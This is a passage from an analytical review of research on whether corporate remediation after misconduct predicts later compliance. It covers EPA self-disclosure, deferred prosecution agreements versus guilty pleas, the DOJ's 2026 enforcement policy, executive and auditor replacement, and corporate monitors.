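The improvement was clear only among facilities with clean records. Among those with a recent citation, the 7% fall could easily have been due to chance, but the plausible range is wide and includes an improvement as large as the overall average. A test of the difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.06, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if there were no true difference. This suggests that the groups differ, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that disclosure by a facility with a recent citation is worthless.

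Toffel and Short also could not tell why the facilities with poor records failed to improve. Some may have disclosed a minor violation to win goodwill, with no plan to change. Others may have meant to keep their promises but lacked the staff or skill to do so. The difference doesn't matter for predicting whether violations will recur, but a regulator would need to punish the first group and train the second.

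Short and Toffel's later study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), supports the division by record. Among facilities that had promised to police themselves, those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were closely watching both them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

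Close watching and explicit threats both put pressure on a facility, but they change the meaning of a promise in different ways. Regular inspections give the facility a reason to keep its promise, because inspectors may discover a broken one. A threat aimed at one facility gives even an unwilling manager a reason to make a promise.

The fall in inspections is consistent with this. Regulators relaxed most towards the facilities that improved, but they kept inspecting them. Facilities in the sample averaged 0.64 inspections a year, and a 23% cut from that level would still leave about one every two years. The result gives no reason to think that the improvement would have lasted if inspections had ended.

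The result for poor records in this study seems to conflict with the car studies, where brands with weaker reputations improved more. But records and reputations measure different things. Customers can think poorly of a brand that has never broken a rule, and they can punish it by buying another car. A factory with several citations has shown that official penalties don't always change its behaviour.

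### Willingness after exposure

Once a newspaper or regulator has exposed a company's conduct, the company can no longer move first to correct it. However quickly the repair chain cancels its false charges, it is like a carmaker whose defect is already public, and its reversal is little evidence of what it would have done if nobody had noticed. Under the EPA's policy, the reversal would not count as voluntary.

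The chain can still be the first to reveal another problem. While checking its old bills, it might find that it had also overcharged for tyres, which the newspaper had missed, and tell customers before anyone asked. A chain with a lot still to hide would be less likely to do this. Such disclosures are closer to the ones that preceded improvement at the EPA's facilities, and prosecutors give credit for self-reports for the same reason.

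Even then, an observer should adjust the forecast only modestly. If the 23% reduction for clean facilities carried over to corporate offences, which no study has tested, a 12% chance of another offence would fall to about 9%. The effect on corporate offences could well be smaller, because toxic releases are often accidents, whereas overbilling makes money. The EPA's policy also excluded violations that had caused serious harm or resembled another from recent years, which are the cases most like a repeated scandal.

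If regulators had already fined the chain for overbilling in the past few years, the same disclosure would be weaker evidence. It might reflect real remorse, but facilities with poor records also made disclosures, without clearly improving. It would then matter more whether someone will keep sending test cars to the shops, because facilities more often kept the promises that inspectors could check.

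## Deferred prosecution compared with guilty pleas

Prosecutors can still charge a company that breaks the terms of a DPA or NPA, but they have less to threaten a company with once it has pleaded guilty and been convicted. If enforceable promises change conduct, companies should offend less after these agreements than after guilty pleas. One study found that companies with these agreements faced new accusations more often than those that pleaded guilty, while another found that their offending fell more. Both results can be true, and neither study measured how quickly a company reformed.

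### Why prosecutors offer agreements

Prosecutors use deferred prosecution agreements to reform companies without harming innocent employees and investors. American agencies made only 34 such agreements between 1993 and 2005, according to *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019). The number rose sharply after the Justice Department, in response to criticism of the Arthur Andersen case, named deferred prosecution as an option in its guidance. Few companies will risk an indictment, so prosecutors can expect them to accept almost any demand.

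The reforms can cost far more than the penalty. Walmart paid $137 million in 2019 to settle foreign-bribery violations but estimated that it had spent more than $900 million on internal investigations and compliance improvements, as Syrena Shirley reports in *Crime and Punishment*.

The evidence that agreements protect employees and investors is weaker than Arthur Andersen's collapse suggests. Markoff, cited by Shirley, found that no conviction between 2001 and 2010 put a company out of business, though prosecutors may have avoided convicting the most fragile companies. De Franco and colleagues compared 109 companies that had signed agreements with 496 that the government had prosecuted. After three years, the change in sales was 11.2 percentage points lower at the companies with agreements, and the change in staff numbers was 11.0 points lower. Their shares also did worse. These results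 cast doubt on the claim that agreements protect employees and investors, but they are weak evidence about reform, because a company that won contracts through bribery should lose sales when it stops.

### The case that leniency invites repetition

Critics argue that a settlement without a conviction is too light a punishment to deter a company's next offence. Haugh and McCartney (2024), in *DPA Discounts*, found that prosecutors had consistently discounted penalties in foreign-bribery agreements over more than ten years. An agreement may also do a company less harm the next time it is in court. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*, federal sentencing guidelines count an earlier deferred prosecution agreement as part of an individual's criminal record but not a company's.

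Claypool concluded from Public Citizen's count of 38 repeat offenders that the agreements don't prevent companies from reoffending. *Ethics of Deferred Prosecution Agreements for MNEs Culpable of Foreign Corruption* reaches a similar conclusion from legal scholarship and cases of multinational companies that offended again. Lists of repeat offenders show that the agreements sometimes fail, but critics also need the reoffending rate for companies that pleaded guilty to show that agreements fail more often than convictions.

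### More accusations, but fewer crimes than before

In a 2025 paper in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, De Franco, Small and Wahid compared nearly 300 American cases from 2000 to 2019. Companies with a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement were 13.2% more likely to face a new accusation than companies that had pleaded guilty.

The 13.2% figure could be a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. If 15% of companies faced a new accusation after a guilty plea, a relative increase of 13.2% would make the rate after an agreement 17%, which would hardly change a forecast. A gap of 13.2 percentage points would make it 28%. The result also depends on whether the comparison allowed for differences in size, industry and type of crime.

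Shirley studied 212 settlements that American public companies made between 2001 and 2018, of which 127 were deferred or non-prosecution agreements and 85 were guilty pleas. Shirley compared each company with its own past before its first settlement, as Toffel and Short did with factories, and then compared the changes after agreements with those after pleas. The model also adjusted for changes in size, sales growth and share-price behaviour, and for whether the industry attracts many lawsuits.

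The table gives the change in the yearly probability of each event, in percentage points.

| Later event | Original crimes covered | After a DPA or NPA | After a guilty plea | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that led to federal prosecution | All | −14 | +2 | 0.04 |
| Crime that led to federal prosecution | Financial | −18 | −21 | 0.89 |
| Accounting misconduct punished by the SEC | All | −8 | 0 | 0.12 |
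| Accounting misconduct punished by the SEC | Financial | −10 | +8 | Below 0.01 |
| Regulatory violation | All | +7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Regulatory violation | Financial | +9 | +15 | 0.31 |
| Severe restatement | All | +3 | +6 | 0.31 |
| Severe restatement | Financial | +8 | +10 | 0.44 |

Shirley concludes that agreements deter serious crime and accounting misconduct but not regulatory violations, but the table supports only part of that. Regulatory violations rose after agreements, but the difference between agreements and guilty pleas could easily be due to chance. Among companies with financial crimes, these violations rose more after guilty pleas. Agreements show the clearest advantage in accounting misconduct after financial crimes. In the same group, companies that pleaded guilty were also more likely to have weak accounting controls afterwards.

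The 14-point fall in prosecuted crime is too large to come from preventing repeat offences, so it is weaker evidence for agreements than it looks. Shirley's 212 settlements involved 184 companies, of which only 22, or 12%, settled more than once. Only a few per cent of companies can have been committing a second offence in a typical year, so preventing all of those offences could not have lowered the yearly rate by that much.

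Most of the fall probably reflects the end of the original crime. Shirley's measure counts every year in which a company committed a crime that prosecutors later punished, and every company in the study had committed one before it settled. The rate was therefore almost bound to fall, and to fall further for companies whose original crime had lasted longer. A company that bribed officials in six of the eight years before its settlement and never again would show a fall of 75 percentage points, while one that dumped waste in one of those years and never again would show a fall of 12.5 points.

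Prosecutors resolved 38 of the 43 foreign-bribery cases with agreements and 30 of the 34 environmental cases with guilty pleas. If bribery schemes usually last longer than environmental offences, agreements would seem to work better even if no company ever offended again. The advantage of agreements disappears when the comparison is limited to financial crimes, which supports this explanation. But that group contained at most 18 guilty pleas, so the estimate for pleas is very imprecise.

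The two studies also measure different things. Suppose that companies with agreements broke the law in 40% of years before they settled and 20% afterwards, while companies that pleaded guilty did so in 10% of years both before and after. Agreements would then be associated with a large improvement, as in Shirley's study, but also with twice as much later misconduct as guilty pleas, which is the direction of the 2025 result. Someone who wants to know whether an agreement changes a company needs the change in misconduct, while a forecaster deciding whether to trust the company needs the later level.

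The comparison also depends on what each study counts as a repeat. A company is more likely to be accused than federally prosecuted, and large companies attract more of both. Shirley's data on regulatory violations give the date of each penalty but not of the conduct, so Shirley assumed that the conduct took place two years earlier. If a regulator took four years to finish a case, a violation from before the settlement could appear to come after it. This error was more likely for companies with agreements, because 64% of them faced a parallel regulatory action, while the data show none for companies that pleaded guilty.

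### Which companies get agreements

The two groups of companies already differed before they settled. In Shirley's data, those with agreements had average assets of about $75 billion, compared with $28 billion for those that pleaded guilty. Prosecutors used agreements in 29 of 33 cases in finance, insurance and real estate. They have a reason to avoid convictions, because a convicted bank can lose its licence and a convicted supplier can lose its government contracts. They may also prefer an agreement when a trial would be expensive and its result uncertain.

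This sorting alone could produce a large gap in repeat offending. Prosecutors used agreements for 93 of the 111 financial crimes and 34 of the 101 other crimes. Suppose 30% of companies with a financial crime and 10% of the others offend again, whichever kind of settlement they sign. The repeat rate would then be 25% after agreements and 14% after guilty pleas.

Selection bias can also make agreements look more effective than they are, because some companies had already begun to reform before they signed one. The net direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, and adjusting for company size would remove only part of it.

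A fairer test would compare companies of similar size that had committed the same kind of crime at about the same time. It would count only offences that began after the settlement, and follow every company for the same number of years. Shirley's prosecution data end in early 2019, and Shirley estimates that punishment comes two to four years after misconduct ends, so a company that settled in 2016 had little time to offend again and get caught. To test whether speed matters, researchers would also need to know when each company changed its practices.

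The small number of cases is a harder problem. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repeat rate from 12% to 18%, a study would need about 550 companies of each type. American public companies made only 212 settlements in the eighteen years that Shirley covered, so at that pace collecting the sample would take more than ninety years.

### The policy of March 2026

The Department of Justice published its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases, apart from antitrust, on 10 March 2026. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes three paths:

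1. A company that reports itself, cooperates and remediates in good time escapes charges, unless there are aggravating circumstances. It must still give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims.
2. If a company reports itself but the department already knew, or if there are aggravating circumstances, it can get an NPA lasting less than three years. It needs no monitor, and its fine is 50% to 75% below the guideline range.
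3. For all other companies, prosecutors decide. Those that cooperate once an investigation has begun may get up to 50% off the fine.

A settlement from the past five years, or an older one over similar misconduct, normally rules out the first path, but prosecutors may still decline to charge a past offender that has reported itself. If they don't decline, the second path still offers it an NPA unless there are "particularly egregious" or multiple aggravating circumstances, according to Paul, Weiss. The policy is therefore stricter about who counts as a past offender, but one that comes forward can still receive most of the leniency. Dykema's *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces Enforcement Priorities With Five Focus Areas* reports that the department's new fraud division has similarly said it will pursue organisations that "frequently engage in fraud" and reward those that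 disclose and remediate.

The policy will make future comparisons harder. Companies that report themselves promptly and have clean records will tend to avoid charges, and studies like Shirley's leave out companies that prosecutors decline to charge. A larger share of the companies that sign NPAs will be past offenders or will have reported too late. Repeat offending after NPAs could then rise even if every company behaved as it would have under the old rules.

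The five-year rule might also give researchers a better comparison than they have now. Two companies might report new misconduct, each with an earlier settlement over something unrelated. If one settled four years and eleven months ago and the other five years and one month ago, only the first counts as a past offender, although the two may otherwise be alike. Comparing many such pairs could show whether an NPA leads to better conduct than no charge at all. But few companies will fall so close to the cutoff, and some may delay a report to get past it.

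### How prosecutors judge timeliness

The policy rewards speed without defining it precisely. Apart from the 120-day limit in whistleblower cases, companies need only report "reasonably promptly".

Earlier cases give little more guidance. Gaskin (2026) examined nearly two dozen enforcement actions from the past decade in *What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure*. Nine companies had received credit for timely disclosure, but the documents gave a measurable period for only two. One company reported within three months of identifying possible misconduct, and within hours of confirming it. The other told the government within two weeks of its board learning of the problem. Neither period is a limit that another company could rely on, and none of the letters granting credit explained when the period for timely disclosure begins.

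Companies more often lost credit for disclosure because someone else had come forward first. The software company SAP began cooperating immediately after South African journalists published allegations against it, but it got no such credit. Walmart reported misconduct in Brazil, China and India before the government knew of it, but also got none, because an investigation into related conduct in Mexico was already under way. The chemicals company Albemarle is one of the few that lost credit because they were slow. It reported more than nine months after confirming misconduct, which prosecutors judged too late.

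Official credit is therefore a poor measure of speed. A company can act within a day and get no credit, while another that took three months gets full credit. Gaskin's cases also concern disclosure, which a company can make while its controls are still broken, so this credit does not identify companies that remediated quickly.

### Prompt remediation as a sign

The comparisons of DPAs with guilty pleas don't show whether timely remediation predicts future compliance, because they don't separate companies that reformed early from those that reformed late. The closest test is Shirley's comparison of agreements with different terms. Of the 127 agreements, 88 required a new or improved compliance programme, 36 a monitor and 19 a compliance overseer. None of these terms was associated with a significant further fall in prosecuted crime. There were so few repeat offenders that the comparison could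 have missed a real benefit, and reforms that prosecutors order may work differently from those a company chooses.

A forecaster should not change their estimate of a company's later conduct because it signed a deferred prosecution agreement instead of pleading guilty. Credit for timely remediation deserves little more weight unless the company can show what it changed and how it tested the change. The accounting evidence is more useful on those points.

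The size of the official reward is another reason for caution. Suppose the car-repair chain reports itself to prosecutors after the newspaper story and qualifies for the second path. Its fine would have been at least $20 million, so it saves at least $10 million. To qualify, it has to scrap the bonus that led to the overbilling, which had earned it $3 million a year. The agreement lasts less than three years, so a chain that plans to restore the bonus afterward gives up less than $9 million. It comes out ahead, and until the agreement expires it looks the same as a chain that has reformed.

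## Replacing chief executives, directors and auditors

Investors tend to react well when a company fires its chief executive after a scandal, especially if the successor comes from outside, but there is much weaker evidence that the company then behaves better. Of three studies that followed companies after a change of leaders, one found more repeat offences, one found fewer and one found no clear difference. Dismissal might therefore be no better a sign of reform than an apology or a refund, even though it can be both quick and a real sacrifice. The evidence is somewhat more favourable for changes of auditor. None of these studies compared quick dismissals with slow ones.

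Many companies that change leaders after a scandal would have changed them anyway. *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* examined companies that announced restatements in 1997 or 1998. Within two years, 60% had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35% of companies of similar age and size in the same industries. If the restating companies would otherwise have lost managers at that 35% rate, more than half of those with a departure would have had one anyway. Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues (2006), in *A changing of the guard*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave after a material restatement as their counterparts at other companies. Even so, when a company has a new leader a year after a scandal, an observer can't assume that the board removed the old one because of it.

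Researchers have judged these replacements by investors' reactions, by whether the company regained its reputation, and by whether it offended again. A company can do well on the first two measures and still break the law, because investors and analysts mostly see what it chooses to show them.

### What investors reward

A board that dismisses its chief executive can make them a scapegoat, implying that the rest of the company is sound, or bring in someone new to signal that the whole company will change. Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015), in *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, found that investors can respond well to either approach after a material restatement, but respond less well to a compromise between them. Companies that appointed an outsider had a positive market reaction of 3.85%. Investors reacted worst when the company appointed an interim chief or named no successor. A board that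 fires its chief executive on the day of the exposé without a successor ready may therefore alarm shareholders, even if the public sees the firing as decisive.

Investors also respond to credentials. In *How firms respond to financial restatement*, Gomulya and Boeker (2014) paired 352 restating companies with 352 that had not restated. The more severe the restatement, the more likely the company was to choose a successor who had already been a chief executive, had turned round a troubled company or had attended an elite university. The stock market, financial analysts and the press all reacted better to such appointments. An elite education had the strongest effect, although Gomulya and Boeker consider it perhaps the least informative about whether the person can fix the problem. Unlike education in Spence's model, hiring an elite graduate doesn't separate good companies from bad, because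 a company that plans to keep cheating can do it too.

In the working paper *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010) studied 437 restatement announcements to see whether a new leader protects a company that has to admit wrongdoing again. Share prices fell by about 5.3% in the four days around a company's first restatement, but by about 2% around later ones. Files and colleagues found similar falls each time, so this difference is not settled. A recently appointed outsider reduced the fall by 4.8 percentage points, while a recently promoted insider made no detectable difference. Moore and colleagues expected outsiders to help repeat offenders most, but they had only 23 such cases, and the extra effect was not statistically significant.

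Smaller losses after a scandal are good for shareholders, but Moore and colleagues argue that they give companies more licence to offend again. *Punishment Announcement, Corporate Performance and Executive Turnover*, a study of Chinese companies, raises the same concern. It found that replacing executives could reduce the damage that an official punishment did to a company's performance, which would weaken the regulator's deterrent. Neither study measured whether companies that limited the damage in this way went on to offend more.

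### Boards rebuilt after fraud

Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, followed 87 companies that the SEC had identified as fraudulently manipulating their accounts. In the year before detection, they had fewer outside directors than similar companies, fewer financial experts on their audit committees and fewer audit committee meetings. Their chief executives were also more likely to chair the board that supervised them. Three years after detection, they had about as many outside directors as the comparison companies, and their audit committees met more often.

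Analysts and large investors did not return in greater numbers, which Farber takes as a sign that the companies still lacked credibility. Yet companies that improved their governance had better share returns, even after adjusting for profits. The study shows that companies rebuild their boards after a scandal and suggests that shareholders value this. It does not show that rebuilding a board prevents further fraud, because Farber did not measure repeat fraud.

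Goh found that companies with more independent directors repaired their accounting controls sooner. This gives some reason to expect a benefit from replacing directors, but much of the advantage seems to have come from boards that were already good. A board rebuilt under pressure may not work as well, particularly if the new directors are formally independent but owe their seats to the chief executive.

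### Whether companies offend again

*Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?* (Dao, Huang and colleagues, 2014) uses 1,485 yearly observations to study companies that filed restatements in 2004 and 2005. Companies that replaced their chief executive, finance chief or both were more likely than companies that kept both to restate again, and to restate because of an SEC investigation. They also used accruals more aggressively to manage reported profits.

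Dao and colleagues report that the later restatements were mainly attributable to the new managers rather than to errors left by their predecessors. They suggest that upheaval in senior management distracts people from the accounts, and that new managers feel pressure to meet high expectations. A new chief executive also has a motive to make the first year look bad, because the predecessor will get the blame, and the following years look good. Accounts distorted in either direction may need correcting later. Still, new managers inherit the old staff and systems, so an error made in their time may come from weak controls that they did not create.

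Chi (2012) found the opposite in *Reoccurrence Of Financial Restatements*, a doctoral dissertation at Morgan State University. Of 460 companies that restated their earnings in 2003 or 2004, 178 (39%) restated again within three years. Companies were less likely to do so if they had replaced their chief executive or finance chief, improved their controls, or moved to one of the four largest audit firms.

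The conflict is hard to resolve because both studies count any later restatement as a repeat, and their periods overlap in 2004. The new leaders in Chi's sample may more often have arrived as part of a wider repair, which would fit Imdieke's finding that repairs of several kinds lasted better. A statistical model can include whether a company improved its controls but not how thoroughly, so some of the benefit of better controls may be wrongly attributed to the new leader.

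*Meet the new boss*, a student thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, looked for effects beyond accounting. It followed companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American public companies, from 2000 to 2024, and took their offences from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties imposed by federal agencies. It used a proportional hazards model to estimate whether events such as a dismissal raised or lowered the rate of later violations. The thesis predicted fewer repeat violations after a dismissal, and fewer still if the successor came from outside the company or had ties to a charity, but none of these made a statistically significant difference.

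The thesis concludes that dismissal signals change without producing substantive reform. The result doesn't establish this, because a real but modest benefit could also fail to reach statistical significance. Violation Tracker also covers offences ranging from fraud to unsafe workplaces and pollution, and a large company's penalty over one warehouse may have little to do with who runs the company. A student thesis deserves less weight than a journal article on the same question, but this is the only one of the three that tests how dismissals relate to misconduct in general.

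### Severe cases cost more chief executives their jobs

*CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud* (Land, 2010) reports that, among companies that restated their earnings between 1996 and 1999, those whose chief executive left within a year were more likely to be the subject of an SEC enforcement release, which indicates fraud, in later years. This seems to count against replacing leaders, but the SEC can take years to finish a case, and many of these releases probably concerned the misstatement that the company had already corrected rather than a new offence.

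Land also found that chief executives were more likely to leave after severe restatements. If the SEC also acts more often on severe misstatements, it will cite more of the companies that lost their chief executive, even if the departures made no difference.

The severity of a misstatement can hide a real benefit of dismissing the chief executive. Suppose 100 companies have serious misstatements and 100 have minor ones (the numbers are invented). Boards dismiss the chief executive in 60 of the serious cases and 20 of the minor ones, and a dismissal lowers the chance of another restatement.

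| Original misstatement | Restated again after a dismissal | Restated again without one |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Minor | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All | 33 of 80 (41%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

Dismissal helps in both kinds of case, but the companies that used it do worse overall because most of them had grave misstatements. This could explain Dao and colleagues' result if their adjustments missed part of the difference in severity. The same bias makes Chi's result harder to discount, because it should have made companies that changed leaders look worse, yet they looked better. But Chi's comparison may overstate the benefit of changing leaders if boards that take a scandal seriously do this along with many other useful things.

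### Whether the right person leaves

Individual leaders probably affect misconduct. *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, Kutter's 2022 dissertation at the University of Potsdam, examined 28,590 violations by public companies between 2000 and 2018. Its model allowed each chief executive to have a personal tendency towards more or fewer violations. These tendencies accounted for at least 56% of the explained variation in the number of violations, which is only part of the total variation.

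In another essay, Kutter and Katharina Weiß tracked executives as they moved between companies. Adding the chief executive's identity to a model of misreported accounts raised the share of variation it explained, adjusted for the number of variables, by 3.6 percentage points. Adding the finance chief's identity raised it by 9.4 points. The finance chief's greater influence was especially clear in fraud cases. A company that fires its chief executive after an accounting scandal but keeps its finance chief may therefore have removed the less influential of the two.

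Boards don't necessarily dismiss the people who contributed most to the misconduct. *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements?* (2025) compared 59 cases of personal misconduct by chief executives, such as inappropriate relationships or falsified credentials, with more than 300 financial scandals between 1997 and 2020. Chief executives were five times more likely to lose their jobs over personal misconduct than over financial fraud, according to the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*. Aaron Hill, who led the study, explains that a chief executive can blame a fraud on someone else. Strong recent results also helped chief executives survive a financial scandal, but helped little after a personal one.

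So a dismissal depends partly on how easily the chief executive can deny responsibility and how much money the company is making, and neither shows whether the board has found the cause. Dismissal is most likely to help when the misconduct was the executive's own, because removing the executive then removes the cause. In the car-repair chain, the cause was a bonus on every part sold. If the board fires the chief executive but keeps the bonus, the incentive to overbill will remain under the successor.

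### Outsiders, insiders and executives who leave early

In the 2025 study, boards often recruited outsiders to reassure the market after financial scandals, but more often promoted insiders after personal ones. Companies have done both after other kinds of wrongdoing. Siemens hired an outsider after its bribery scandal, and Wells Fargo first promoted an insider after its scandal over unauthorised accounts.

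An outsider wasn't involved in the old scheme, so has nothing to conceal, and has fewer friends to protect. But an outsider doesn't know where the problems are and may have to learn about them from the people who caused them. Investors' reactions seem to depend on the case. *Investor Perceptions of CEO Successor Selection*, by Connelly, Ketchen and colleagues, found that investors welcomed an outsider after a failure of competence but were indifferent to insiders and interim chiefs. The Radboud thesis is the only one of these studies to test separately whether companies that appoint outsiders have fewer later violations, and it found no significant advantage.

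Hiring a chief executive with a strong record elsewhere doesn't guarantee better conduct either. Kutter measured chief executives' ability by the revenue they generated or by how investors valued them. Companies with more able chief executives had more violations outside finance, such as pollution and workplace safety breaches. The difference was small. Among companies with at least one violation, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability was associated with about 2% more violations.

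Some executives hired from outside may have left a company that was itself under investigation. The SEC often investigates companies without telling the public, and in *Jumping Ship*, Holzman, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied chief executives' departures around these investigations. Chief executives were more likely to leave in the months before an investigation became public. When an investigation never became public, departures rose shortly after it began. Those who left before any disclosure found new posts about as often as chief executives from companies not under investigation. An earlier version of the paper also reported that hiring such a person raised the new employer's risk, but the abstract of the August 2025 revision does not mention this, so the finding deserves little weight for now.

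These early exits also make Moore and colleagues' result harder to interpret. Some of the new outsiders in their sample may have replaced chief executives who left because they expected the restatement, not because the board had decided to reform.

### New auditors

Replacing auditors is the only change that more than one study linked to fewer repeats and no study linked to more. Chi found fewer repeats among companies that moved to one of the four largest audit firms, and Files and colleagues found fewer among companies that changed auditors before announcing the restatement.

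A change of auditor is also uncommon enough to distinguish between companies. According to Ideagen's *Restatements and their ripple effects*, 25% of companies that restated in 2023 changed auditor that year, compared with 11% of those that did not restate. But the reason for the change matters, since a company may have hired a stricter auditor, or its old one may have resigned because it no longer trusted the managers. Chi's finding gives no reassurance about a company that moves to a smaller audit firm.

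The benefit also concerns errors in published accounts. A new auditor would check whether the repair chain had recorded its revenue correctly, but would not normally inspect a car to see whether a mechanic had fitted the part.

### A fairer comparison

A fair test of whether removing leaders prevents repeat offences would need the same precautions as a fair test of settlements. It would also need some boards to have changed leaders for reasons unrelated to the severity of the misconduct. Directors' politics might be one such reason. Park argues in *Political ideology of the board and CEO dismissal following financial misconduct* that politically conservative boards are more likely than liberal ones to dismiss a chief executive after financial misconduct. If so, two companies with the same misstatement might make different decisions about their chief executives only because of who sat on their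 boards. But conservative directors may also supervise managers differently, and the comparison would then attribute the effects of that supervision to the dismissal. Retirements scheduled before the misconduct was discovered would avoid that problem, though there would be fewer of them.

The most useful study would compare companies that changed both leaders and controls with those that changed only one or neither. If dismissals mainly shift blame, companies that changed only their leaders should reoffend as often as those that changed nothing. If the leaders caused the misconduct, dismissing them should reduce repeat offences even without new controls. Restatements are common enough for such a study. Detecting a fall in the repeat rate from 38% to 30% would take about 550 companies in each group, and Dao and colleagues drew 1,485 observations from restatements filed in two years.

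On present evidence, a forecaster should keep roughly the same estimate of a company's future conduct after it replaces its chief executive, finance chief or directors. A move to a larger auditor justifies a slightly lower estimate of the chance of another restatement, but not of other offences. If the repair chain fires its chief executive in the first week, that alone is no reason to expect honest bills. The forecast should improve if the chain scraps the bonus, whether the old chief executive or a successor does it.

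## What outside monitors change, and what happens after they leave

A company that appoints a new chief executive still decides for itself whether its reforms are working. With a corporate monitor, it no longer decides alone, because the monitor also reports to prosecutors. In *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) found that companies with monitors committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than comparable companies while the monitor was there. After the monitor left, the two groups no longer clearly differed. This is a reason to expect somewhat fewer violations during a monitorship, but not to assume that the improvement will last. The study did not measure how quickly companies reversed course.

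### How a monitor is chosen, paid and given access

The Justice Department's Criminal Division handles many of the largest corporate cases. Its head at the time, Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, set out how it chooses a monitor:

1. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Candidates must certify that they have not worked for the company in the past two years. The company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years after the job ends.
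2. Prosecutors interview the candidates and can ask for others.
3. They recommend one to a standing committee, which includes senior officials and an ethics officer.

The company pays for the monitor and the monitor's team of lawyers and accountants. Under the 2025 rules, each agreement must cap hourly rates, and prosecutors must approve a cost estimate before each phase of the work.

Gibson Dunn describes the terms of three recent monitorships, at Glencore, Raytheon and TD Bank. Each monitor could inspect the company's premises, records and internal systems, question its employees and run its own tests. The monitor sent its reports to the company and the Justice Department at the same time. The company had to adopt every recommendation by a deadline unless it persuaded the department otherwise.

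A corporate monitor's reports usually go only to the company and the government, so the public learns little more than that there was a monitor. In the car-repair example, by contrast, the outside firm published the bills from its test cars, so any customer could judge the result.

Monitors can find misconduct they weren't appointed to look for. Under a 2005 agreement over securities fraud, a monitor at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb reported to prosecutors every quarter, and managers could read the reports only after prosecutors had. The monitor uncovered an unrelated antitrust violation, and the chief executive lost his job.

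Like a chief executive hired from outside, a monitor has fewer friends to protect but knows less about the business. Gallo and colleagues found that 72% of the monitors they could identify were former prosecutors. A company can dismiss an auditor at will, but not a monitor.

### Violations before, during and after

Gallo and colleagues studied 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. They counted each company's violations in Violation Tracker, the penalty database that the Radboud thesis on dismissals also used.

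The study used difference-in-differences, as Toffel and Short did with factories. It compared the change at monitored companies with the change at unmonitored ones over the same years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that violations go from ten a year to nine at monitored companies and from ten to twelve at the others. Without monitors, the first group would presumably have reached twelve too. The estimated effect is three fewer violations a year, or 25%, even though the monitored companies' total fell by only one.

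The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without monitors. This is plausible, because their violations did not differ significantly before the agreements. But prosecutors don't assign monitors at random. Companies that had disclosed their own misconduct were about 20 percentage points less likely to get one. Companies with more independent directors were also less likely to get one. Monitors were more common when penalties were large or changes to the board were compulsory.

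To allow for these differences, Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. They matched companies on features such as size, penalty and share of independent directors. They also gave more weight to the unmonitored companies that most resembled the monitored ones. In another version, they used software to compare the wording of the agreements, leaving out the passages about monitors, and dropped companies whose agreement resembled no other. The table gives their main estimates as percentages.

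| Comparison | While the monitor was there | After the agreement ended |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 23% fewer violations | 9% fewer |
| Matched on company and agreement features | 25% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Reweighted to resemble monitored companies | 27% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Similar wording in the agreement | 18% fewer | 2% fewer |

Gallo and colleagues conclude that violations returned to their earlier level, because none of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero. That is the most likely reading, but the data don't establish it. For all companies, the 95% confidence interval after the agreement runs from 26% fewer violations to 12% more, so the reduction during the monitorship could have lasted in full. In the matched comparison, about half the reduction seems to have remained, though that could be chance.

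The reduction over an average monitorship is also smaller than the study's figure of 8 to 12 fewer violations per company. That figure is 18–25% of the average of 46 violations, which companies accumulated over twenty years, but the average monitorship lasted 31 months. At an even pace, a company would have about six violations in that time, and a monitor would prevent 1 to 1.5 of them. The median company had only 20 violations over the twenty years, so its monitor would prevent about half a violation.

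Most of these violations had little to do with the crimes that led to monitoring. Employment offences made up 37% of the total, environmental offences 25% and foreign bribery 2%, although 27 of the 59 monitors were appointed after foreign-bribery cases. When Gallo and colleagues left out violations of the same type as the original offence, the result hardly changed.

This is surprising if remediation works by removing a particular cause. Perhaps a monitor makes managers more careful about rules in general. There were too few later bribery cases for the study to show whether a bribery monitor prevents bribery. Shirley's comparison of agreements, which covered only crimes that led to federal prosecution, found no significant further benefit from requiring a monitor.

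As with Shirley's regulatory violations, the dates are for the penalties, not the conduct. Some penalties imposed after a monitor left may be for conduct during the monitorship, which would make the rebound look larger than it was. The delay between conduct and penalty is probably shorter for the workplace and environmental offences that make up most of the count than for fraud or bribery.

### Whether regulators looked away

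Recorded violations might also fall because other agencies relax when they know a monitor is in place. Gallo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that 92% of monitored companies and 87% of the others had faced a parallel lawsuit or regulatory action over the original misconduct, a difference that could easily be chance. But those cases concern the old offence, so they are weak evidence of how closely agencies watched companies after a monitor arrived.

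Inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency are a better check. Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the agency inspected the two groups during the agreements. However, among companies inspected at least once, monitored companies had an estimated 23% or so fewer inspections than the comparison group's trend implied, with a plausible range from 45% fewer to 6% more. Inspections may therefore have fallen by about as much as violations did.

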